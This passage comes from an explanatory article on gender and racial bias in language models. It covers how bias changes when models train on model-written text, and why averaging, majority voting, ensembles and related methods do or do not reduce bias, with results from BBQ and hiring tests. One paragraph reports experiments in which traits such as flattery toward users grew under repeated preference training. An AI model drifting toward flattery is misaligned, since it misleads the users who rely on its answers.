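A loop can strengthen, weaken or reverse the bias it starts with. Kovač and colleagues also trained chains of models on tweets by US senators, varying the mix of left-wing and right-wing posts. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing mixes became more moderate, a moderately left-wing mix moved further left, and a moderately right-wing mix became left-wing. All four results would fit a pull towards one position slightly left of centre.

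If gender bias behaves the same way, the outcome depends on which models write the text. For example, stories by the assistants that Chen and colleagues tested could raise women's share in later corpora but also pass on the stereotyped order of occupations.

A feedback loop can also remove a group altogether. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image generators and classifiers on each other's output. On a collection of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared. Selecting training batches that represented every group reduced the harm.

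### From a small model to large ones

An experiment on a model with half a billion parameters can show that model-written text can widen a gender gap that human text leaves unchanged, but not how large the effect would be in a model trained on trillions of tokens. Each training round in this study used only two million tokens of biographies, which would be a tiny part of a modern corpus. Kovač and colleagues found that the properties of one kind of text, such as Reddit posts, seldom affected how model output changed in another, such as Wikipedia, so training on model-written biographies might not widen the gap in stories or hiring advice.

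A larger model may reproduce the proportions in its corpus more accurately, which would make δ smaller. But *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that larger models generally degrade more when synthetic data differ substantially from real data.

The closest test on larger models found little amplification. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery or a low opinion of humanity and trained successive versions on their predecessors' output. When they trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on documents, restarting from the same model every round, a trait grew by their definition in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits did grow reliably when they continued preference training from the latest model and marked its answers as better than the original model's. Restarting from the same model each round largely removed this effect.

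None of the seven traits was a social bias, and the training sets were small. But the result suggests that repeated preference training is a greater risk than stray model-written pages in a corpus. If users keep rewarding a slightly stereotyped style and a developer keeps updating the same model on their choices, each round pushes the model further toward that style.

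## When averaging or voting can reduce bias: the arithmetic

Combining multiple answers to the same question, whether from one model or several, removes some kinds of error but not others.

### Shared preference and noise

Suppose a model rates job applicants from 1 to 10. Each rating has three parts:

rating = fair rating + b + e

Here b is the shared preference, the part of the error that recurs in every draw, and e is noise, which varies at random from draw to draw and averages zero. In a name-swapping test, the fair rating is the one that the same profile gets under the other name. The average of N ratings is off by b plus the average of N noise terms. Positive and negative noise terms partly cancel, which gives

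expected squared error = b² + σ²/N

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Statisticians call b the bias and σ² the variance. Only the variance shrinks as N grows.

Suppose a model rates applicants from one group half a point lower than equally qualified applicants from other groups, and its ratings have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For that group, the expected squared error of a single rating is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, mostly from noise. In the average of four independent ratings, the penalty and the noise contribute equally. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 but leaves the penalty at 0.5, so the expected squared error is 0.26, nearly all of it from the penalty.

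Averaging can even make the outcome worse for the penalised group. If an employer rates two equally good applicants once each and picks the one with the higher score, the penalised applicant loses about 64% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. Averaging ten ratings each raises this to 87%, and averaging 100 raises it to above 99.9%, because noise is less likely to put the penalised applicant ahead by chance. But averaging also makes the result less arbitrary and the penalty easier to measure, and an employer who knows that the penalty is half a point can add it back.

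The formula assumes separate draws, but five estimates that a model lists within one answer depend on one another. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found no reliable reduction in cognitive biases from such lists.

### How much of a measured bias could cancel

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Volatility*, split the gender bias of twelve language models into a steady part and a variable part. They first posted the work as *Prejudice and Caprice*, after the two parts. From 10,000 Wikipedia articles they collected sentence frames such as "The [occupation] said that", and weighted each frame by how often it occurred. They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to male and female words as the next word. With an equal split as the reference, the lean in one frame is

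lean = 2 × P(male word) − 1

which runs from −1 (always female) to +1 (always male). The total score is the average size of the lean, ignoring its direction. The steady part is the size of the average lean, so opposite directions cancel. The variable part is the difference between the two.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the probability of a female word after "The nurse found that" was 88%, and the probability of a male word after "The nurse announced that" was 97%. The leans are −0.76 (toward female) and +0.94 (toward male). If the two wordings were equally common, the total bias would be 0.85, made up of a steady part of 0.09 and a variable part of 0.76. Averaging over the two wordings would remove the variable part, which is nearly all of this bias.

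The nurse example is far from typical. Across all occupations, Llama 2's total bias score was 0.708, of which 0.700 was steady, so averaging over every wording would hardly have changed its bias. The steady part made up 77% of the total for ALBERT, a small model from 2019, and more than 90% for each of the other eleven models. On a similar test for race, the variable part reached 29% of the total for BART but was close to zero for Llama 2.

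The variable part is zero whenever the model leans the same way on every wording, even if it leans slightly on some and strongly on others. A low value therefore means that the leans seldom point in opposite directions, not that the model is consistent. Averaging can cancel leans only when they point in opposite directions.

This variation is between wordings, so a user would have to rephrase the question to average it out, not just sample repeatedly from one prompt. The models are also old, and most of the common frames are "said that" frames, so the trends may be more useful than the levels. In a series of GPT-type models from 137 million to 20 billion parameters, the steady part tended to grow with size and the variable part to shrink. The chat versions of Llama 2 had a smaller steady part and a larger variable part than the base versions, so post-training left somewhat less bias, and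 averaging could remove more of it.

### Voting

Many questions have answers that can't be averaged, so users take the most common answer instead. The usual argument for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority is right more often as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

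The theorem also works in reverse, because voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is stereotyped. If each draw has a 60% chance of giving the stereotyped one of two answers, the majority is stereotyped about 68% of the time with 5 draws, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If the chance is 40%, the figures are 32%, 15% and 2%.

With three options, a stereotype can win a vote with less than half of the answers. Suppose that on an ambiguous BBQ question a model answers "unknown" 40% of the time, follows the stereotype 45% of the time and goes against it 15% of the time. Single draws give a bias score of 45 − 15 = 30. If the most common answer wins, the stereotype wins about 71% of votes with 101 draws and 96% with 1,000, so the score approaches 100 as the number of draws grows. If "unknown" instead has 45% and the stereotype 40%, single draws give a score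 of 25, which is only slightly better, but voting moves the score towards zero.

A narrow lead also takes many draws to settle. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower limit on how often the vote picks the right answer:

1 − (M − 1) · exp(−nθ²/2)

where M is the number of options, n the number of draws and θ the right answer's lead over its closest rival. With three options and a lead of five percentage points, the formula guarantees 95% only after about 2,950 draws. The true requirement is roughly 900, still far more than most users would pay for.

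A wide margin looks reassuring, but how reassuring it should be depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the chance that one vote is right, in a choice between two answers. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

When each vote has a probability p = 0.7 of being right, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as a 2–0 majority. At p = 0.4, a 5–0 majority is right only about 12% of the time. If the 60% of votes that are wrong favored a stereotype, unanimity would be a sign of the stereotype rather than of a sound answer. A user who sees only the votes cannot tell these cases apart.

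### Why an average accuracy is not enough

Majority voting can make a model's answers more stereotyped on some questions even if fewer than half of its answers are stereotyped overall, because the chance of a stereotyped answer differs between questions. Suppose that chance is 20% on 70 questions out of 100 and 80% on the other 30. Single draws are then stereotyped 38% of the time. With 101 draws per question, Condorcet's formula with p = 0.38 predicts that fewer than 1% of majorities will be stereotyped. The correct figure is about 30%, because the majority is stereotyped on almost all of the 30 questions and almost none of the 70. Voting lowers the overall rate from 38% to 30%, but it raises the rate on those 30 questions from 80% to nearly 100%.

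The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this problem to common causes. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses, and if a witness lies convincingly, most jurors will be wrong together. Their votes are independent only for a given body of evidence, and on some evidence the typical juror does worse than a coin toss. In a more realistic version of the theorem that allows for this, the majority vote still becomes more accurate as the jury grows, provided that helpful evidence is more common than evidence that misleads to the same degree. But accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence is helpful, plus half of those in which it favours neither side.

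The prompt and the model's parameters are the common cause of repeated draws from a language model. The draws are independent for a fixed prompt, but taking more of them cannot correct the answer to a question on which the model's probabilities favour the stereotype.

### What happens to a thousand stories

How generating many outputs affects bias also depends on what people do with them. For example, a model might write 1,000 stories about engineers, 80% of them about men.

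If a publisher prints all the stories, readers get roughly 800 about men and 200 about women. Producing more stories preserves these proportions, but it lets an editor choose among them, and the editor could print 200 of each.

If a researcher scores the engineer in each story as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, the average is 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.013, which is a precise measurement of the model's preference. Similarly, if the stories give female engineers salaries 5% lower than male engineers, averaging by gender will show a gap of about 5% however many stories there are.

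If software takes a vote on the engineer's gender, the result is a man. Even small votes strengthen the lean toward men. If the software sorts the stories into 200 groups of five and keeps the more common gender in each group, about 188 of the 200 results, or 94%, will be men. Voting makes an 80% majority nearly universal, much as a temperature near zero does.

The result of a vote can depend on which answers are counted as the same. In the earlier example, Elias was the most likely of the four names, but the three women's names were more likely combined. Voting on the name therefore selects Elias, even though voting on gender would select a woman. Whoever designs the voting procedure chooses how to group the answers, perhaps without noticing that this affects bias.

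### Combining several models

Different models can have different biases, so combining them could in principle cancel what repeated draws from one model cannot. Suppose that N models have errors with the same variance σ², and that the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The formula comes from adding N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρσ², then dividing by N². Averaging ten models reduces a standard deviation of 1 to 0.32 when ρ = 0, but only to 0.74 when ρ = 0.5. Two independent models would reduce it to 0.71, and no number of models with ρ = 0.5 can bring it lower than that. *SLMJury* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of small language models that grade answers. Its best panel of three beat the best single grader by 0.06 percentage points.

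The formula covers errors that vary from question to question. Any preference the models share on every question adds b² to the squared error, as before. Biases cancel only where they point in different directions. If three models penalise a group by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points, their average penalises it by 0.4, which is more than the least biased model's 0.3. If the first penalises it by 0.5 points but the others favour it by 0.3 and 0.1, the average penalty is about 0.03.

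In hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, while one later model favoured Black names by 3.01. If an employer sent each applicant to one of the two at random, these gaps would partly cancel, leaving a gap of about 0.45 points in favour of Black names. Each applicant would still face a biased model, though, and most of the later models leaned the same way, so combining only those would cancel little.

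Voting across models has a similar limit. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when models tend to fail on the same cases, even a very large committee keeps making errors. It also shows that correlated errors can change how many votes a committee should require before it acts, when wrongly accepting something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. The paper's statistical model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, predicted the losses on new items.

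The required number of votes matters for social bias too. In the BBQ example where each draw has a 45% chance of giving the stereotyped answer, suppose the software names a person only if more than half of the draws agree on that person, and otherwise answers "unknown". With 101 draws, the stereotype wins about 16% of the time, instead of 71% under a simple vote. Unlike a simple vote, this rule requires more agreement to name a person than to answer "unknown". It fails if the stereotype's share is above one half, and it will sometimes return "unknown" when the text does give the answer.

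### Why ensembles of classifiers can narrow gaps

Some of the optimism about combining models comes from image classifiers. A common method trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, this method surprisingly raised accuracy more for the minority group than for the majority. The minority group's accuracy also kept rising with as many as 20 networks, after the overall average had levelled off.

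Splitting the error into steady error and noise explains how both this and the reverse can happen. The squared errors in the table are invented, and the noise is assumed to be independent between networks.

| Group | Steady error | Noise | One network | Twenty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: majority | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.051 |
| Case A: minority | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| Case B: majority | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
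| Case B: minority | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.101 |

In case A, the networks were trained on few examples of the minority, so their errors about it depend heavily on chance, and averaging shrinks the gap from 0.08 to 0.004. In case B, the networks all make the same mistakes about the minority. Averaging reduces error for the majority, so the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.048.

Later experiments found both patterns. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial patient data in which only 20% of the patients were men and 40% of the women had a wrong diagnosis label. Going from one network to 20 raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and almost closed a 1.9-point gap between the sexes. On chest X-rays, with 40% men in the training data, accuracy for women started lower and improved most. The gap was smallest with three networks and then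 widened again, because larger ensembles became more accurate for women than for men. Their results also show that if the task is harder for one group, that group may need more than half of the training examples.

*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 combinations of task and group on photographs of faces and on X-rays. Averaging the predictions of ten networks always improved performance, but in several tasks it widened the gaps between groups. When the networks classified faces as younger or older, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, and so did the difference between men and women in how often they received the positive label. The ensemble correctly identified more of the positive cases among men but no more among women. In a few other tasks, the ensemble was fairer than a single network.

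The group whose predictions varied more between networks gained more from averaging. To test this, Schweighofer and colleagues built two artificial groups from pictures of clothes. In one, each example joined two different pictures of the same type of garment, so networks could learn to rely on either picture. In the other, each example showed one picture twice. Only the group with two different pictures benefited from averaging. They undid the added unfairness without losing accuracy by choosing a separate decision threshold for each group, but this requires knowing each person's group.

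The fairness of an ensemble's members does not reliably predict the fairness of the ensemble. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) examined 168 ensembles that programmers had published for data tables such as census and credit records. One combined nine classifiers for credit data, and women received the favourable prediction 20.3 percentage points less often than men. Removing two members cut the gap to 14.8 points, although both were fair when tested alone. A classifier can reject men and women at the same rate and still cast the deciding votes mainly against women, if the other members are more often split over women. With all nine members, counting votes instead of averaging probabilities reduced the gap only slightly, to 19.5 points.

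Sampling one language model repeatedly reduces bias less than these ensembles do. Each network in an ensemble has its own training run, so averaging removes some of the random effects of training. Twenty answers from one language model all come from the same parameters, so they share the random effects of its training, and averaging the answers doesn't remove them.

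## Drawing many answers from one model

The usual way to combine several answers from one model is self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 for arithmetic and commonsense questions. The user asks the model to reason step by step before answering, and software samples several responses at a temperature above zero so that they differ. The software then compares only the final answers and returns the most common one.

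The method suits arithmetic because a sum has one right answer and many wrong ones. If 40% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 10% of the votes and the right one wins. But an ambiguous BBQ question has only two wrong answers, and most of the mistakes fall on the same one because of a stereotype.

### A plain vote on BBQ

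*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It took 100 questions from each of BBQ's eleven categories and had four small, openly available models answer each question eight times at a temperature of 0.6. The table compares three ways of choosing a final answer: the first draw, a plain vote among all eight, and a filtered vote that counts only answers whose reasoning a second model judged unlikely to lead to a biased conclusion. A stereotyped error is a wrong answer that matches the stereotype. All figures are percentages of the 1,100 questions.

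| Model | Stereotyped errors: first draw | Plain vote | Filtered vote | Accuracy: first draw | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.82 | 16.45 | 11.36 | 65.64 | 69.09 | 75.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.36 | 12.36 | 7.36 | 66.27 | 72.64 | 77.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.27 | 4.00 | 2.55 | 89.45 | 90.00 | 91.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.64 | 2.55 | 1.73 | 85.45 | 90.00 | 90.73 |

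Converted to counts, the percentages show that the four models' first draws contained a total of 419 stereotyped errors and 606 other errors, such as answering "unknown" when the text gives the answer. The plain vote reduced the stereotyped errors by 30 (7%) and the other errors by 134 (22%). Compared with the plain vote, the filtered vote had 136 fewer stereotyped errors but only 2 fewer other errors.

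One would expect this if the stereotyped errors come mostly from a preference shared across the answers, which voting preserves, and the other errors are more random.

Qwen3-1.7B is a partial exception, since the plain vote cut its stereotyped errors from 40 to 28. The smallest changes may be due to chance. For Llama-3.2-3B, the counts are 185 and 181 errors, and the comparison uses only one first draw per question.

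### Compared with a simple instruction

A vote over reasoned answers can even do worse than a single answer without reasoning. In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) gave three models 2,118 ambiguous BBQ questions and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the percentage of questions answered "unknown", which is the correct answer to all of them. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to avoid bias and stereotypes.

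| Model | No reasoning | One chain | Vote over four chains | No reasoning, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 91.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.2 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 89.4 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models, and the vote recovered only part of the loss. For GPT-3.5, the answers that were still wrong after the vote also leaned further toward the stereotype. If every wrong answer named one of the two people, the vote raised the share of stereotyped answers from about 37.7% to 38.6% and lowered the share of answers against the stereotype from 17.0% to 15.3%.

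One sentence of instruction helped far more than three extra draws, but such instructions can also increase errors on questions that do have an answer, an effect that can't be measured with ambiguous questions alone. Ramineni and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to use only the given text and to beware of bias. With Qwen3-14B, errors on ambiguous questions fell from 1.30% to 0.16%, while errors on answerable questions rose from 11.06% to 29.15%. In most of the new errors, the model answered "unknown" even though the question had an answer.

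The extra computation can also be used to check an answer instead of drawing more answers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had a model review its own answer for logic, missing information and stereotyped assumptions, then revise it up to three times. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 90.1%. When a second copy of GPT-4o-mini reviewed the answers in a separate conversation, accuracy reached 93.5%.

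One question asked whether a Hindu or a Mormon visitor to a farm was looking for an animal to sacrifice. GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu visitor. It gave its reasoning full marks when reviewing it in the same conversation, but no marks in a new one. Both reviews used the same parameters, so the model could recognise the mistake, though the reviewer had help from a prompt that named the criteria and included three worked examples. Taking a vote among the model's answers doesn't involve checking them for mistakes.

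### A more favourable result

Voting looked better in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, by Mohapatra, Subbiah and colleagues, which tested occupations and pronouns. They used FLAN-T5 Base, a small and now old model, and drew ten answers per prompt. When they asked whether words such as "doctor" refer to a man, a woman or neither, the model correctly answered "gender-neutral" for 45% of the words without reasoning, 55% with one chain of reasoning and 61% with a vote. "Soldier", for example, changed from male to neutral. Voting helps in this way when "neutral" is already the most common answer for a word but does not come up in every draw.

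The study's results are less clear for prompts that placed the occupation in a sentence with no clue to the person's gender. The right answer was again "neutral", but the model never gave it. It answered "male" 91% of the time without reasoning, 80% with one chain and 66% with a vote. Mohapatra and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias because the answers became more balanced between the two genders, although every answer was still wrong.

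Voting alone would also be unlikely to produce that change. For voting to lower an average of 80% "male" to 66%, the model would have to answer "male" almost every time for two thirds of the sentences and slightly less than half the time for the rest.

For the task of filling in a missing pronoun, the researchers asked the model to list every pronoun that would fit and kept the longest of ten lists instead of taking a vote. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 52% for one chain. The rule favours lists that include "they", so the improvement comes from the selection rule, not from agreement among the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method masks the bias stored in the model without reducing it.

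### What the BiasTrace filter checks

The filtered vote in the BiasTrace experiment also depends on a rule for choosing among answers. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads the question, the options and one chain of reasoning, then marks the chain 1 if it is likely to end in a stereotyped conclusion and 0 if it is not. Its instructions describe five warning signs:

- attributing a trait to a social group without support in the text
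- overthinking, such as returning to the same options more than three times
- bringing in outside claims about social groups, such as crime statistics
- bringing in other outside knowledge about the topic
- speculating about the purpose of the question

The instructions also list dangerous combinations, such as overthinking together with outside claims about a group. The software takes a majority vote among the chains marked 0, or uses the plain vote if the judge rejects all eight.

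The list came from an analysis of about 125,000 chains from two larger Qwen3 models. Only 0.72% of the chains ended in a stereotyped error, but the rate reached 30% where overthinking occurred with a group assumption or outside claims about a group. Overthinking was the strongest predictor of the listed behaviours, and it still predicted errors after Ramineni and colleagues controlled for reasoning length. Openly attributing traits to a group predicted errors mainly on ambiguous questions. A filter that only searched for offensive statements would therefore miss many chains that go wrong.

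*Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a Muslim and a Mormon were both running from a place where a bomb then exploded, and a model had to answer who had planted it. The model first wrote that the text did not identify the bomber. It then wrote that some extremist groups had carried out bombings, and chose the Muslim.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether biased reasoning steps affect the answer. They had GPT-4o score each step for bias, deleted every step that showed any, and gave the remaining reasoning to an ordinary chat model. The chat model was more accurate with this filtered reasoning than with the full reasoning on all four sets of questions. In two sets, it had answered correctly on its own, so part of the gain may only mean that the full reasoning no longer misled it. But accuracy also rose in the two sets where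 it had been wrong on its own.

A single answer takes one call to a model, whereas the filtered vote takes sixteen, eight to the model and eight to the judge. The judge is also far larger than any of the four models it checked. It may be able to answer ambiguous questions correctly with "unknown" on its own, and reject chains that lead to any other answer. Comparing the filtered vote with the judge's own answers to the 1,100 questions would show whether the small models' votes add anything.

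The filter was also developed and tested on the same benchmark, although on different models. It needs written reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B often produced none at its lowest effort setting.

### Weighting answers by a learned fairness score

Another approach uses less compute by training a small model to do the judging. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, had four Llama models reason about 4,395 BBQ questions, producing about 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased, and the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human readers on 75% of a sample, while the readers agreed with one another on 88%.

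To make a decision, the software draws 32 chains and averages the fairness scores of the steps in each one. If r_k is the average for chain k, the chain's vote counts as

weight_k = exp(r_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. Here τ controls how much fairness matters. A very high τ gives every chain the same weight, as in a plain vote, and a τ near zero lets the fairest chain decide alone.

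In one example, two chains reached opposite conclusions about whether a 21-year-old Black defendant was likely to reoffend. The chain that treated his race as irrelevant rated the risk low and scored 0.931, while the one that cited his race rated it high and scored 0.699. At the researchers' usual setting of τ = 0.2, the first chain counts exp(0.232 / 0.2), or about 3.2, times as much as the second. If all the chains on each side had these scores, the stereotyped answer would need more than 76% of the draws to win, instead of just over half. The method therefore makes it harder for a shared preference to win, but a strong enough preference still can.

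Hall and colleagues tested the model on three tasks: predicting reoffending from COMPAS, a set of US criminal records; moderating toxic comments; and guessing people's occupations from their biographies. They mainly measured how much the rates of false alarms and correct detections differed between groups. With chains from Llama-3.2-3B, the weighted vote narrowed these gaps in all three tasks compared with both a single chain and a plain vote, with no significant loss of accuracy. The gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%.

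The plain vote sometimes widened the gap. When the task was moderating comments that mentioned Christians or Muslims, the combined gap was above 60 percentage points with a single chain and wider with a vote over 32 chains. The fairness weights lowered the gap by more than ten points and raised accuracy by about four.

The score measures how a chain is worded, which can differ from the reason for its answer. Hall and colleagues describe two chains about another Black defendant. One mentioned a racial statistic but relied on his short record and concluded that the risk was low. The other relied on race throughout and concluded that the risk was high. They scored 0.7443 and 0.7450, so they received nearly the same weight. The score counts every step equally, and the labels tended to mark any mention of a group as biased.

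Ramineni and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between these fairness scores and how much each defendant in a COMPAS sample contributed to the racial gap in GPT-OSS-120B's predictions. Their own judge's scores had a correlation of 0.38. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hall and colleagues use the score to compare chains about the same defendant, whereas the correlation compares different defendants. The contribution is also zero for everyone the model rates as low-risk, however biased the reasoning, so it is a crude test of either method.

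### REQUAL-LM and the answer nearest the average

Voting only works if a program can count the answers. For lists and longer texts, *REQUAL-LM* (Ebrahimi, Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024) proposed averaging the answers' meanings. Its experiments used Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, both since superseded, but their design is unusually good at separating the effect of averaging from the effect of a penalty for bias.

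The software draws several outputs, usually 5 or 30. If the task is to choose people from a list, it shuffles the list each time, because models favour names near the top. A second program turns each output into a vector, a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software averages the vectors. It then returns the output whose vector is closest to the average. The answer is always one the model wrote, which matters when a list must contain only real candidates. When the researchers instead asked a model to rewrite a biased list, it added people who were not in the pool.

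A further step adds the penalty. The software calculates a bias score β for each output, in these experiments its similarity to a vector for men minus its similarity to a vector for women. Before averaging, it gives each output the weight

w_i = 1 − (β_i − β_min) / (β_max − β_min)

where β_min and β_max are the lowest and highest scores in the sample. The output most similar to the vector for men gets a weight of zero, and the one most similar to the vector for women gets a weight of one.

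The researchers tried both versions on sentences with a missing word. In one, a chief executive orders a cleaner out of the room because "he" or "she" wants privacy. The table shows how many of the 375 completions followed the stereotype, went against it or were neutral.

| Completion | 5 outputs, plain average | 5 outputs, weighted | 30 outputs, plain average | 30 outputs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
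| Stereotyped | 169 | 106 | 175 | 117 |
| Against the stereotype | 81 | 149 | 82 | 144 |
| Neutral | 125 | 120 | 118 | 114 |

The reduction in bias comes from weighting the outputs. With a plain average, going from 5 to 30 outputs left the number of stereotyped completions about the same, though slightly higher. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that, in the tasks that involved choosing people, the output nearest the plain average was about as biased as the model's first response. Sampling still matters, because weighting can only favour a less biased answer if the sample contains one.

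The weighted version produced more completions against the stereotype than for it, and did not produce more neutral ones. When the task was to choose billionaires from a list, the number of women per man rose from 0.65 to 1.21. The formula gives the most weight to the output at one end of the scale, even if another is closer to neutral, so it can push results past an equal split. Whether 1.21 is too high depends on how many women were on the list and how well they met the criteria.

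The paper's definition of harmful bias also excludes bias that sampling cannot remove. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the lowest bias among all valid outputs "inevitable" and count only the excess as harmful. This makes sense for a summary of a text about a woman, which has to mention her. But if a model never writes about a female carpenter, the definition treats that absence as inevitable too. The researchers accept that their method cannot remove biases built into the language model or the program that produces the vectors.

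### Asking again in the same conversation

All these methods draw each answer separately, without showing the model its earlier ones. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 separate draws with asking the same question 30 times in one conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of separate draws, but within a conversation it gave each digit close to 10% of the time. Raising the temperature reduced the bias much less. Even at 1.5, the model chose 7 in about 40% of separate draws.

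The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but the model now calculates probabilities from text that includes its earlier answers. After several 7s, another 7 looks less random, so other digits become more probable. The first answer has none before it, so it still has the full bias. A user who needs only one answer gains nothing from this method unless they pick one at random from the whole conversation.

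Vo and colleagues asked eight models about nine topics, including gender and race, and worded each question in four ways. The table shows how often, on average, GPT-4o gave its most common answer.

| Type of question | Separate draws | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four options | 77% | 29% |
| Opinion or free description | 89% | 68% |
| Difficult factual question | 68% | 39% |

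On easy factual questions, the favourite answer was nearly always correct and its share hardly changed. The smaller change for opinions matters most for social bias, because the opinion questions included requests such as describing a technology company's chief executive as one of four ethnicities. More of the preference remains when a model is asked for a description than when it is told to choose at random, an instruction that makes an even spread part of the task.

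The researchers quantified this comparison with the B-score, which is an answer's share among separate draws minus its share in the conversation. The score for 7 is about 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A high score signals that the model overuses an answer when asked only once. A score near zero can mean either that the model chose fairly in both settings or that it had the same strong preference in both. When asked to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, GPT-4o chose Biden in every separate draw and on every turn of the conversation, which gives a score of zero. An equally persistent stereotype would also score zero, so the measure can miss the biases that are hardest to remove.

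In 2025 Zhang and colleagues, who had linked the loss of variety in post-training to raters' preference for familiar text, proposed a related method called verbalized sampling. The user prompts the model for several different answers at once, say five, with a probability for each. The user or a program can then draw one answer according to those probabilities. As in a repeated conversation, the earlier answers are in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them.

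The model also generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer if asked separately. More variety in the list does not guarantee a change in its social make-up. Suppose a model nearly always invents the same woman when asked for one engineer, and invents four different women and one man when asked for five. The names and stories are more varied, but if the five stated probabilities are equal, 80% of the engineers are still women.

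### Whether a wider spread is fairer

Users may want a wider spread in stories and pictures of social life. A publisher who needs thirty characters could ask for them in one conversation and get a more varied cast than from thirty separate requests. The result still depends on the choice of reference. If the prompt lists four ethnic groups, an even spread gives each 25%, whatever its share of the population, and splitting one group into two would change all the shares.

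BBQ shows why the same spread can be a poor goal for judgements about people. Vo and colleagues repeated their comparison on its ambiguous questions with four models, after removing the option "unknown". The person a model named more often in separate draws received 94% of the answers on average, and 77% in a conversation. The researchers count this drop as less bias, and the guesses did become less one-sided. But nothing in the text supports naming either person, so a model that alternates between them still makes an unfounded accusation every time. The figures also do not show which choice was the stereotyped one, because they rank the two people only by how often the model chose them.

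Making a model's answers more varied can also shrink a gap between groups without improving any decision. Suppose a model recommends 60% of the qualified applicants from one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants from another. If a program replaces half of its recommendations with coin tosses, the rates become 55% and 45%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. Every applicant's result depends more on luck, and if the coin tosses also apply to unqualified applicants, more of them may be recommended. Likewise, if a model evens out its answers when asked about applicants one after another in the same conversation, it may reject someone partly because it recommended the previous applicant.

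## Why different models share the same biases

Models from different companies often lean the same way, even though their developers train them separately. For example, all ten models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote stories that overrepresented women relative to the US workforce. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote programs with similar biases about the same traits, including age, sex and marital status. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most pairs of models tended to favour the same side on matters of opinion, and pairs from the same family usually agreed more closely.

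### What the models have in common

Models can become similar by sharing text corpora, fine-tuning data or training methods, or by training on each other's answers. All of these happen. For example, Common Crawl is widely used, many developers fine-tune on the same public collections of example answers, and OLMo 3's training data includes answers from GPT-4. But the claim that this sharing gives large models the same social biases is still mostly an assumption. Testing it would require training large models with and without a particular shared dataset or method, which is expensive, and the closest experiments used much smaller systems.

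Shared data has the best experimental support. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained simple classifiers for related tasks, such as predicting from census records whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the classifiers learned from the same people. In the other, each learned from different people in the same population. The researchers then calculated

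H = share of people whom every classifier gets wrong / product of the classifiers' error rates

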